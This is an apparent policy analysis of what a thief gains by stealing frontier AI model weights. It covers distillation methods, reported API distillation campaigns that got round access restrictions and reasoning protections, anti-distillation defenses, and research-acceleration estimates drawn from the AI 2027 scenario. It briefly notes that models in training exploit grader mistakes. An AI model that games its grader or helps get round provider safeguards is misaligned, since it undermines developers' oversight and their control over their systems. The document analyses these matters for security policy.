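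Generating attempts takes most of the compute. With 10,000 tasks, eight attempts at each and 100,000 tokens per attempt, one pass takes 8 billion tokens. Epoch AI's estimates for long tasks imply about 140 tokens a second per GB200 chip, so 1,000 chips would need about 16 hours for one pass and about a month for fifty. In practice it would take longer, because the chips have to wait for tests to run and for the slowest attempts to finish. Still, a thief with even a few percent of the 100,000 accelerators assumed earlier would have enough compute to do it.

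The thief would more likely run short of training tasks. Mistral improved Large 4 with three extra weeks of training in its own environments. CNAS notes that China's industry for supplying reinforcement-learning environments and expert-written data is less developed than America's, which includes Scale AI and Mechanize. So a Chinese thief might find it harder than the victim to keep improving the same weights.

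A capable model can help fill that gap, though. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic alleges Alibaba used Claude for work on reinforcement-learning environments. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a source of reward by having it grade answers against written criteria. CNAS explains that some tasks need a stronger grader than others. Almost anything can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large program still works after being converted to another programming language.

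A thief could use the stolen model in both roles without anyone's permission. But a model in training tends to exploit its grader's mistakes, and a stolen model grading its successor would share many of the successor's blind spots. The method should therefore work best in fields like programming and mathematics, where tests or proofs can replace much of the grader's judgment.

### Using the stolen model as a teacher

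A thief that has the model might still want to distil it into another one. The new model could be smaller and need fewer chips, or have a design that the thief's engineers know how to train and improve. It would also be easier to sell or publish than the stolen model, whose weights the victim might recognize.

In the simplest kind of distillation, the student trains on sampled text, meaning the teacher's written answers. Before picking each token, the teacher calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but the written answer records only the token it picked. A student trained on all the probabilities learns more from the same sentence.

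Suppose the text so far is "Take the tablets with", and only three tokens are possible. The teacher gives "food" a probability of 0.6, "water" 0.3 and "milk" 0.1. The student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A standard measure of the student's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's:

loss = sum over all tokens of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

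In this case:

0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.243 − 0.086 − 0.069 = 0.088

The loss is zero only when the student matches the teacher on every token. To reduce it, the training software changes the raw score behind each of the student's probabilities in proportion to *p* − *q*. It raises "food" by 0.2 and lowers "water" and "milk" by 0.1 each, which moves all three probabilities toward the teacher's.

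Training on sampled text treats each sampled token as the only correct answer. One time in ten that token is "milk". The software then raises "milk" by 0.8 and lowers the other two by 0.4 each, although the student's probability for "milk" was already too high. Over many samples these corrections average out to the same +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, so a student can learn the same thing from text alone, but it needs more text to do so. Estimating the teacher's 10 percent for "milk" to within about one percentage point takes around 900 samples at this one position, while the teacher's probabilities give the figure exactly. The saving in a real run is much smaller than 900-fold, because what a student learns from one sentence carries over to similar ones.

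A thief who holds the weights can also have the student model write text and the stolen teacher model score it token by token, so that the student is corrected on the mistakes it actually makes. Alibaba's May 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models compares this method with reinforcement learning. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 55 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU-hours. Training the model on its own text against a larger Qwen model's probabilities raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU-hours. This is one small model from one company, but the result suggests that access to the probabilities can save a lot of computing power.

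Comparing the student's probabilities with the teacher's is straightforward only if both models divide text into the same tokens. A thief whose own models use a different tokenizer must convert between the two or train a new student with the stolen tokenizer. Storing the probabilities for a billion tokens of text would take 300 TB, assuming a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, so engineers usually keep only those of the most likely tokens or run the teacher alongside the student.

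### Whether the student can pass the teacher

A student model that matched its teacher perfectly would have a loss of zero, and training would no longer change it. Imitation alone therefore moves a student toward the teacher's level, and a smaller student usually stops short of it. In DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1, scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, against 79.8 percent for R1. Starting from the same Qwen model, large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher reached only 47 percent. Distillation was the better way to catch up, but DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

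A student model can outperform its teacher when something other than the teacher is used to check the answers. If a teacher solves a problem in 30 percent of its attempts, eight attempts will include at least one correct solution 94 percent of the time. The thief can discard the failures and train the student on the rest, so that it succeeds on its first attempt more often than the teacher did. Reinforcement learning can then improve the student further. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to imitate strong human players and later beat the best of them after playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who wins, but many valuable kinds of work have no such test.

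A student can also start from a larger base model than its teacher or learn from several teachers with different strengths. In either case, its gains over the stolen model come from the thief's own computing power, data and methods.

### What the weights add to API access

Much of this is possible without stealing anything. Developers sell access to their models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. A competitor can use that access for distillation, usually in breach of the terms of service. The competitor gets the model's text and, at best, the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens.

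A competitor without the weights doesn't normally see the model's reasoning, which is especially valuable for training. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning so that competitors can't train on it. OpenAI protects its models' reasoning too, and its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that this reasoning can help others reproduce the models' capabilities. Someone who holds the weights sees all the reasoning because their own machines produce it.

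A thief running a stolen copy on its own machines avoids the defenses a developer can use against API customers. The developer can cut off a customer's access at any time, and it may serve a different model from the one requested. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a forum post, Anthropic's Fable falls back to the weaker Opus on requests that look like distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, which could spoil their data without their noticing.

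Only a thief's supply of chips limits how many requests it can make to the stolen model. Anthropic alleged in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that these exchanges amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the rate for long tasks, 1,000 GB200 chips running a stolen model the size of Mistral Large 4 could generate 400 billion tokens in about 33 days.

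Distilling a model through its API has two advantages over distilling a stolen copy. The model runs on the developer's chips, which CNAS points out saves Chinese developers' scarce computing power for other uses. The developer also keeps replacing the model with a better one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

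### What distillers have obtained without the weights

The known distillation campaigns are the best available evidence of how much a competitor can get without stealing the model, though most of the numbers come from the companies making the accusations. The accusations go back at least to January 2025, when an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

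Anthropic has published much more detail. After its February disclosure, it sent two senators a letter about Alibaba and, in September, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes the letter. All the counts in this table are Anthropic's own.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
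| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | eWeek |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Infobae |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Infobae |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Infobae |
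| Z.ai | June to July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Infobae |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding their counts would be wrong. According to Anthropic's letter, the Alibaba operators sent the 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that they aimed mainly at software engineering and agentic reasoning. Exchanges also vary in how much data they contain. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent some of their own customers' conversations to Claude and trained on the replies, which would produce a different mix of data from requests designed for training.

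Anthropic's claims about the volume of traffic are probably its most reliable, because it can count requests on its own servers, though outsiders can't check them. It attributes the February campaigns to particular companies with "high confidence", partly from internet addresses and request metadata. It is much harder for Anthropic to see what happened to the answers after they left its servers. Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but Anthropic presumably had to infer that from indirect signs.

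The advisory of September 2026 makes the strongest accusation. In it, NSA, CISA and FBI name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and state that distillation forms the core of these companies' development strategy and is "not merely a supplement". The agencies may have intelligence that they can't publish, and their support makes it less likely that the American companies invented the problem. But the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, yet those two American models came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek did update both R1 and V3 after their first release, so the agencies may have described several campaigns as one, but the original R1 can't have been trained on output from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

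The agencies write that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. According to Infobae's account of the report, Z.ai tried Fable and gave up because its defenses were harder to get past. The agencies and Anthropic could both be right, since Anthropic published only selected cases.

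OpenAI claimed less about results when it disclosed, on 30 September, a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The campaign peaked in late July with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful". OpenAI linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence.

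The most recent allegations have the least public support. In the second half of October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train V4.1-Flash 1017 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, citing people with direct knowledge. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support the claim, and that similar outputs don't prove that one model learned from another.

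Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September allegations.

Even if every allegation is true, the benefit of distillation remains uncertain. Split evenly among the three companies, Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns is at least 50 billion tokens each, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for R1's fine-tuning data. CNAS argues that it would be a remarkable mistake for companies in such a competitive market to go to this trouble for nothing, and cites limited Epoch AI measurements in which distillation improved results on particular benchmarks. But it admits that measuring the gain properly would mean training the same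 model with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closest to American ones in areas like programming and lag on abstract puzzles, but CNAS warns against reading too much into this pattern, which might reflect either what is easiest to distil or what Chinese developers chose to work on.

In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) summarizes the same memo as saying that these companies can't replicate the full capabilities of the originals. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando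 Claude* mentions experts who argue that distillation alone doesn't explain how quickly Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek are improving. So API distillation has probably given these companies a real advantage, but nobody outside them can say how large.

### How API defenses change the value of the weights

A competitor that already distils the victim's models has some of what the weights would give it. Theft would mainly add the original model's output probabilities, its full reasoning and the ability to run it. A company without the access needed for distillation would gain much more from the same theft.

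That changes if API defenses start to work. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data harvested in distillation attacks by about 90 to 99 percent (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). This is the company's own early estimate, and the company can count only the extraction it detects. If the estimate is roughly right, a competitor that depended on Claude's reasoning has lost most of its supply, and stealing the weights would restore it.

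The difference might be large. The earlier follower, at 150 points, needed ten months to reach the leader's 160. Suppose that 4 of the 12 points it gains each year come from distilling the leader's models. If better defenses remove 90 percent of that contribution, the follower gains only 8.4 points a year and needs about fourteen months. Stealing the same model can then save it up to fourteen months instead of ten. The 4 points are invented, and the real contribution could easily be half or twice as much.

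Anthropic's defenses against distillation may not make Claude's weights much more valuable to a competitor that can still distil a comparable model. Sources cited by IBTimes UK said Anthropic's restrictions pushed the Chinese companies toward OpenAI, whose API they considered less well protected. CNAS notes that anyone can distil an open model that has itself learned from an American one, so Chinese developers can also learn from one another.

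A thief could use both the stolen weights and the API. The weights would provide the reasoning and probabilities that the API hides, and any remaining API access would let the thief collect answers from the victim's newer models. The stolen model would then go out of date as a teacher more slowly than its age suggests, at least until the victim cut off that access.

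## Ask whether the stolen model can speed up AI research

A stolen model that is sold as a product or used to train other models loses value each time the victim builds a better one. A model that can do AI research is more troubling, because it could help the thief design, program and test its own next model. The theft would then speed up the thief's future progress as well as giving it a better model now. This is the strongest argument against the view that a thief gets only one snapshot. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has an internal model, GPT-8, that makes its AI research five times faster. A thief running the same model could speed up its own research fivefold, which would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to leap ahead.

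It is doubtful that a thief would get the full factor of five, and the answer depends partly on what the five measures.

### Research labor and research progress

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario of AI development, defines a research multiplier as the speed of algorithmic progress with AI's help divided by its speed without it. Algorithmic progress means finding better ways to turn computing power into capability. If a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it, the multiplier is 1.5. The definition counts the time experiments take to run as well as the time people spend thinking and writing code.

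A labor multiplier is narrower. It is how much faster the researchers' own work gets done, and it is usually the larger number. Suppose an improvement to a training method takes ten weeks to develop. The staff work for five of them and wait for experiments to run on the company's chips for the other five. AI then makes the staff's work five times as fast, so it takes one week. The experiments still take five, and the whole project takes six weeks instead of ten. A labor multiplier of 5 has produced a research multiplier of about 1.67. If *s* is the share of the time that goes on labor and *L* is the labor multiplier:

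research multiplier = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *L*)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much faster a whole process gets when one part of it speeds up. If *s* is one half, the research multiplier stays below 2 however good the AI becomes.

The effect on overall progress is smaller still, because AI also improves when developers use more computing power. *AI 2027* attributes about half of past progress to algorithms and half to compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the fivefold gain in labor in the example makes overall progress about 1.33 times as fast, which is the average of 1.67 for algorithms and 1 for compute.

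This may be too pessimistic, since researchers with more time can get more out of the same chips. They can choose experiments more carefully, catch errors before a run starts, and test ideas on small models first. Economists often allow for this with a formula in which labor and compute can partly replace each other:

research speed = constant × labor^*a* × compute^(1 − *a*)

With *a* at one third, a fivefold gain in labor speeds up research by a factor of 1.71, almost the same as before. But a thousandfold gain speeds it up tenfold, while Amdahl's law still gives less than 2. So the choice of formula matters little for a modest research assistant but a great deal for a model that could replace the whole staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one attempt to measure how far labor can replace experimental compute and reports that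 it was inconclusive. The paper also cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs.

The need for experiments would slow a thief with few chips. Under the second formula, a thief with as many researchers as the victim, the same model and a tenth of the compute would do algorithmic research at about 22 percent of the victim's pace. The stolen model doesn't change that ratio, because it multiplies both sides' labor equally. Running copies of the model is less of a problem. In *AI 2027*, the leading company uses 6 percent of its compute to run AI researchers and 25 percent for experiments. Six percent of the 100,000 accelerators assumed earlier could run around 24,000 agents, far more than the number of researchers at any AI company.

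The thief already has its own AI models. If they give it a research multiplier of 1.5 and the stolen model gives it 3, the theft makes its research twice as fast, not three times as fast. Stealing a model that the thief's engineers could already use through an API would add little. The gain is largest for a model the victim has not released, which is the case Banerjee had in mind.

### The theft of Agent-2

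*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 after about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people, is the best-known attempt to quantify the effect of such a theft. In its fictional scenario, the leading American company, OpenBrain, is about six months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, in mid-2026. Chinese intelligence expects to have perhaps one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, so China's leaders have to choose between stealing Agent-1 immediately and waiting for a better model.

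In the AI 2027 scenario, China waits until February 2027 to steal a model, then takes the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2. By January, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, but only as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at deciding which experiments are worth doing. It triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and OpenBrain keeps it for internal use.

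*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, lists the research multiplier each company gets from its own best model. The last column is calculated by division.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain | DeepCent | DeepCent's multiplier as a share of OpenBrain's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

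DeepCent's multiplier more than doubles in the months around the theft and nearly keeps up with OpenBrain's. But by August DeepCent is progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, and *AI 2027* gives DeepCent's shortage of compute as the main reason. OpenBrain has twice as much computing power at the time of the theft. According to the scenario's notes, DeepCent's chips are also worse on average and of several different kinds, which makes them hard to connect and program. Agent-2 helps DeepCent's engineers fix much of this within about a month, but DeepCent is still short of chips.

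OpenBrain, meanwhile, has used Agent-2 to build Agent-3. It runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast as it would be without AI. The authors call this figure an uncertain best guess and attribute the limited speedup to bottlenecks and diminishing returns. Some of DeepCent's later lag comes from American cyberattacks, which Dean assumes slow its research by 40 percent by December.

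The theft still matters a great deal in the scenario, because it cuts DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain from six months to two. But months are a poor measure of capability when research is this fast. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 to 25 between June and August, so it makes between 20 and 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in those two months. DeepCent's models are therefore probably further behind in capability than before the theft, even though the lag in months is shorter.

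The scenario also doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. A spy at OpenBrain passes algorithmic secrets to Beijing until August, and DeepCent trains Agent-2 further. By August, DeepCent's multiplier is more than three times what Agent-2 gave OpenBrain in January. A thief who took only the weights would presumably do worse.

### Why China steals only one model

China doesn't steal Agent-3 or Agent-4. Agent-3 is around 10 terabytes at full precision, and OpenBrain limits how quickly data can leave its data centers, so the notes estimate that another theft of the same kind would take more than three months. They also estimate that American intelligence would notice preparations for a larger operation. Models improve so fast that a rival has time for very few operations that last months.

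Readers criticised this part of the story soon after it came out. One called it naive to expect a state with insiders at the company to steal a model only once or twice, especially when it could also distil the models through their outputs. A co-author replied that the choice had been a toss-up, and that they had settled on a single theft because OpenBrain could quickly make a second one harder and because China, already only two or three months behind, had less to gain from it. A reader who had commented on a draft later thought that China would probably have stolen a later model too, because models were becoming smaller relative to their ability and easier to compress. If so, the scenario is closer to continuing access than to a single theft, and DeepCent would fall behind much more slowly.

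Dean's assumptions about security rest partly on small polls. At a workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. At a later session, ten participants gave a 46.9 percent chance that the American government would discover a 2027 theft within a month. Dean adjusted this upward and assumed that the government would discover the theft in that time. If the victim doesn't notice the theft, it has no particular reason to tighten its security, which weakens the case for assuming only one theft.

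Other readers questioned how much AI would speed up research. One argued that faster coding can't help very much because good engineers can already implement a well-specified idea in hours, and the hard part is having good ideas. The authors partly agree, since Agent-2 is weak at judging what to study, but they expect later models to overcome this. Another reader found that the forecasting model behind the scenario's dates gave nearly the same results however capable AI was at the start. The authors disputed some of this, but they have since moved their median date for an AI that can replace the best programmers back by about a year and a half.

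The scenario may also overstate the thief's compute. DeepCent has half as much compute as OpenBrain because China has merged its leading AI companies and directs most of its new chips to them. The national estimates given earlier imply that the US has five to sixteen times as much compute as China, and several Chinese companies share China's portion. One of those companies would need its government's help to get close to half of an American leader's compute. AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, also has China steal Agent-2, but it uses the same fictional companies as the first and can't count as independent support.

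### How much AI speeds up research now

The published figures for 2026 are lower than the scenario's. Dean expected a multiplier of 2 at the leading company by December. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the company reported no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI.

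Anthropic has also published more striking numbers, but they mostly measure labor. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people now can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, which Anthropic calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law. A labor multiplier of about four is consistent with a research multiplier below two. In the ten-week example, a fourfold gain in labor gives a research multiplier of 1.6.

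In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. That rapid rise is probably the most important result. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic's index measures who does the work, so we can't calculate from it alone how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74 percent.

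Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described much faster progress that month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". This may contradict his company's system card less than it seems to, because people define the term differently. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth speed up. Anthropic's documents clearly support Amodei's claim in the weaker sense.

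All of these figures come from one company, and outsiders can't check them. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw both sincere belief and "some marketing" in Anthropic's account of its productivity. A company might also prefer a low estimate if a higher one would trigger stricter safety rules.

### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could speed up without any growth in staff or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their answer depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. In their basic model, better algorithms affect the search for further improvements directly, and also indirectly by making AI models more capable researchers. Acceleration sustains itself if:

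direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4 and the indirect effect is 0.3. If algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, the developer finds improvements 0.7 percent faster. It would need to find them 1 percent faster to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate, so growth slows unless the developer adds people or chips. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone has been well below 1.

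Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point of capability makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the gain since coding agents arrived at roughly 9 percent, and it has been rising. They derive that figure from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it is only as reliable as those reports. In a METR note, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say the least certain link is from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress. They still can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

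Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more open to an explosive outcome. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to runaway growth within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation spreads fast enough. But the simulation also counts higher economic output that pays for more research, and that effect would be slow to help someone who had just stolen a model. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts instead that models will become central to AI development while friction keeps progress closer to a straight line, because adding agents and compute brings more repetition and waste.

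Even a feedback loop that passes the threshold might soon stall. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a developer that needs two processes, which take equal amounts of compute. If AI can improve only one of them, the total compute needed can fall by at most half. Further progress then depends on the other process.

### When one theft would have a lasting effect

Below the threshold, a theft can still speed up the thief's progress for a while. In the earlier example, the follower at 150 points stole a model at 160 and kept improving at 12 points a year, against the leader's 15. At 9 percent per point, the extra 10 points would make the follower's research about 2.4 times as productive. If the gain is mostly in labor, and labor takes half of each project, algorithmic progress becomes 1.4 times as fast and overall progress becomes 1.2 times as fast. The follower would then gain 14.4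 points a year and almost keep pace. This estimate is generous to the thief because it assumes the follower had no access to a comparable model before the theft. The leader would also speed up its own research with its next models, which the follower wouldn't have.

A single theft would have a lasting effect on the thief's speed if the stolen model could start a self-sustaining cycle, in which each model helps build a successor that is better at research, using only the chips and people the thief already has. As long as each side's progress depends only on its own resources, the theft saves the thief a fixed number of months, the time it would have needed to reach the stolen model's level by itself. Without a self-sustaining cycle, those months amount to less and less progress as research gets harder. With one, each month brings more progress than the last, so the same head start amounts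 to more progress every year.

A stolen model that speeds up AI research would not by itself erase the victim's lead, because the victim has the same model and usually more chips. In *AI 2027*, AI greatly speeds up DeepCent's research, but DeepCent still falls further behind. A thief could catch up only if it had about as much compute as the victim or if the victim slowed down. In September 2027, OpenBrain has to decide whether to slow down, because its safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

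The victim could test whether the condition holds, since it has the model. It would give similar research teams a computing budget like the thief's. Some teams would use the stolen model and others the best model the thief had before the theft, and the victim would measure how much each team reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The teams with the stolen model would then build a successor, and the victim would repeat the test with that model on the same budget. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a similar criterion, under which a successor must be able to make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and the gains must continue from one system to the next. If the teams with the stolen model made much larger reductions in the first round, that would show that the theft had made the thief faster, but it would take further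 rounds to show that the effect lasts.

Without such a test, the most useful evidence would be the figures that Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish. These include how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is split among staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much compute companies use to run models for research. They also warn that AI might improve quickly at optimizing algorithms, where a computer can check the result, but more slowly at broader work. A thief might then get steadily better at training models efficiently while gaining much less in the abilities it stole the model for, so the test should measure those abilities too.

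## List what the victim still has

A developer whose checkpoint is stolen still has everything it used to create the model. Chips are the easiest of these assets to count, and the developer probably has more of them than the thief. It also has its research methods, training systems, staff, income and customers, and usually a newer model in progress. How soon it pulls ahead again depends on how quickly it can turn these assets into new capability and how long a rival would need to match each of them.

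### Algorithmic insights

Algorithmic insights are methods and design know-how that improve AI systems. Examples in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) include new architectures, better ways of cleaning data, techniques for improving a model after pre-training, and methods for running the finished model faster. The RAND report is based partly on a workshop with 20 experts.

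The report distinguishes between stealing weights and stealing insights. Weights give the thief a capability it can use immediately, without doing any research. Insights provide a "generative advantage" because their holder can apply them to successive generations of models, but they are worth little to anyone without the computing power, data and engineers to train a model. A small criminal group could run stolen weights on a few servers, but perhaps all it could do with a stolen training recipe is sell it to a company that trains models.

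Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. A thief who had obtained the method before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards much easier to use. A thief who had instead stolen a single model trained this way would have had that benefit only in that model, and would still have had to work out how to reproduce it in the next. The two kinds of theft overlap a little because, according to the report, access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

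According to the same report, new insights halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is one and a half halvings a year, or a roughly threefold yearly gain (2^1.5).

Suppose a training run needs 80,000 chips with today's methods. After eight months of progress it needs 40,000, after sixteen months 20,000, and after two years 10,000. If a thief steals the weights today but neither learns the victim's new methods nor finds its own during those two years, the thief would then need eight times as many chips as the victim to train an equally good model in the same time. If the thief also has only a tenth as many chips, the victim has eighty times its effective computing power.

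No serious rival would stand still like this, so eighty to one is an upper limit under these assumptions. The threefold figure is also rough. It is based on *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which gives a range of about 5 to 14 months for each halving. Over two years, the gain would be only about threefold at 14 months per halving, but about 28-fold at 5 months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that some methods save proportionally more computing power in larger training runs. One of them is the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models. A victim with more chips than the thief would therefore gain more from such a method.

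Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some insights give a developer an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A rival can match an insight sooner if it is visible from outside. Anyone who used OpenAI's o1 in 2024 could see that it reasoned at length before answering, but a customer might not be able to detect a small change to a training schedule.

### Aschenbrenner's case for guarding secrets first

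Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that protecting algorithmic secrets was more urgent than protecting weights. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the algorithmic secrets behind it "doesn't do that much" for China. He thought weights would matter enormously once a model could automate AI research, and that any American lead would vanish if China stole such a model. But developers were already working on the methods that would produce it, so he thought the secrets needed strong protection years earlier.

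He estimated that algorithms became roughly three times as efficient each year, and that other improvements added to this. By the time AI could match people at most kinds of work, the accumulated secrets might be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. He guessed that American export controls had raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold, an increase that one year of leaked secrets could cancel out.

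Aschenbrenner also forecast that, unless security improved, American developers would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by about the middle of 2026. He had in mind methods such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which he expected to replace simply training on more text from the internet.

Chinese developers got one of these methods well within his period. OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published how it had trained the model. But nobody has shown publicly that DeepSeek stole the method. Epoch AI treats reasoning models as an example of companies reconstructing an advance once they know it is possible. It estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though it calls its figure for o1 speculative.

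The outcome looks much as Aschenbrenner expected. He thought American companies would be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and in July 2026 scaling01 put Chinese models only five to eleven months behind, depending on the measure. Espionage might explain the small gap, but so might rediscovery and distillation, and the public evidence can't show how much each contributed. If rediscovery explains most of the gap, the secrets were worth less than he thought.

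Aschenbrenner's ranking of secrets above weights also depended on how capable models were in 2024. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, by the company's own measure. The weights of such a model are worth much more to a rival developer than GPT-4's were, as he predicted. Secrets may still matter more, but the gap has probably narrowed.

### Training infrastructure

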